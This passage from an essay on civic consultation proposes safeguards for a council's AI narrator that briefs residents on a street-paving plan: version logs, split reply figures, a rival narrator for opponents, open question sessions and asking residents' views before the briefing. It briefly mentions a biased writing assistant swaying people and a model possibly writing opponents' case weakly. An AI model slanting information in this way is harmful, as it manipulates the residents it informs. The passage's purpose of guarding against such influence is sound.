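The third step adds a comparison because deleting an earlier one, or apologising for it, may not undo its effect. Telling people afterwards that the writing assistant was biased didn't undo its influence, and the crime metaphors influenced people who couldn't remember them.

The log would also let officials separate replies by version. Suppose 400 people reply before the correction and 60% of them support the plan, then 600 reply afterwards and 50% support it. The overall 54% would hide the change, so the council should publish all three figures. The gap wouldn't prove that the bathtub comparison caused the difference, because people who reply early may differ from later respondents in other ways.

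**A rival narrator.** Opponents of the plan would get the same tool, fact pack and number of minutes. They would also approve their own script, since a model may write their case weakly. The Swiss booklet already works on the principle of giving opponents their own say. The council should offer both versions together and vary which comes first. This works less well when a dispute has several sides, or when the people who would lose most have no organisation to speak for them.

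The council could hold an open session early in the consultation where residents put questions to an engineer or an opponent of the plan, and then publish the answers. An engineer who doesn't know how much of the street drains into the paving can say so and then find out. The session would also give people who distrust AI a way to take part.

Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his own view, so that he knows the idea began with him. A reply form could similarly ask residents for a sentence or two before showing them the briefing, and for their full answer afterwards. Many would have little to write about an unfamiliar subject. But a resident who has already mentioned her cellar is less likely to forget it when the narrator uses a bathtub analogy. Officials could also see which concerns had disappeared from the second answer.
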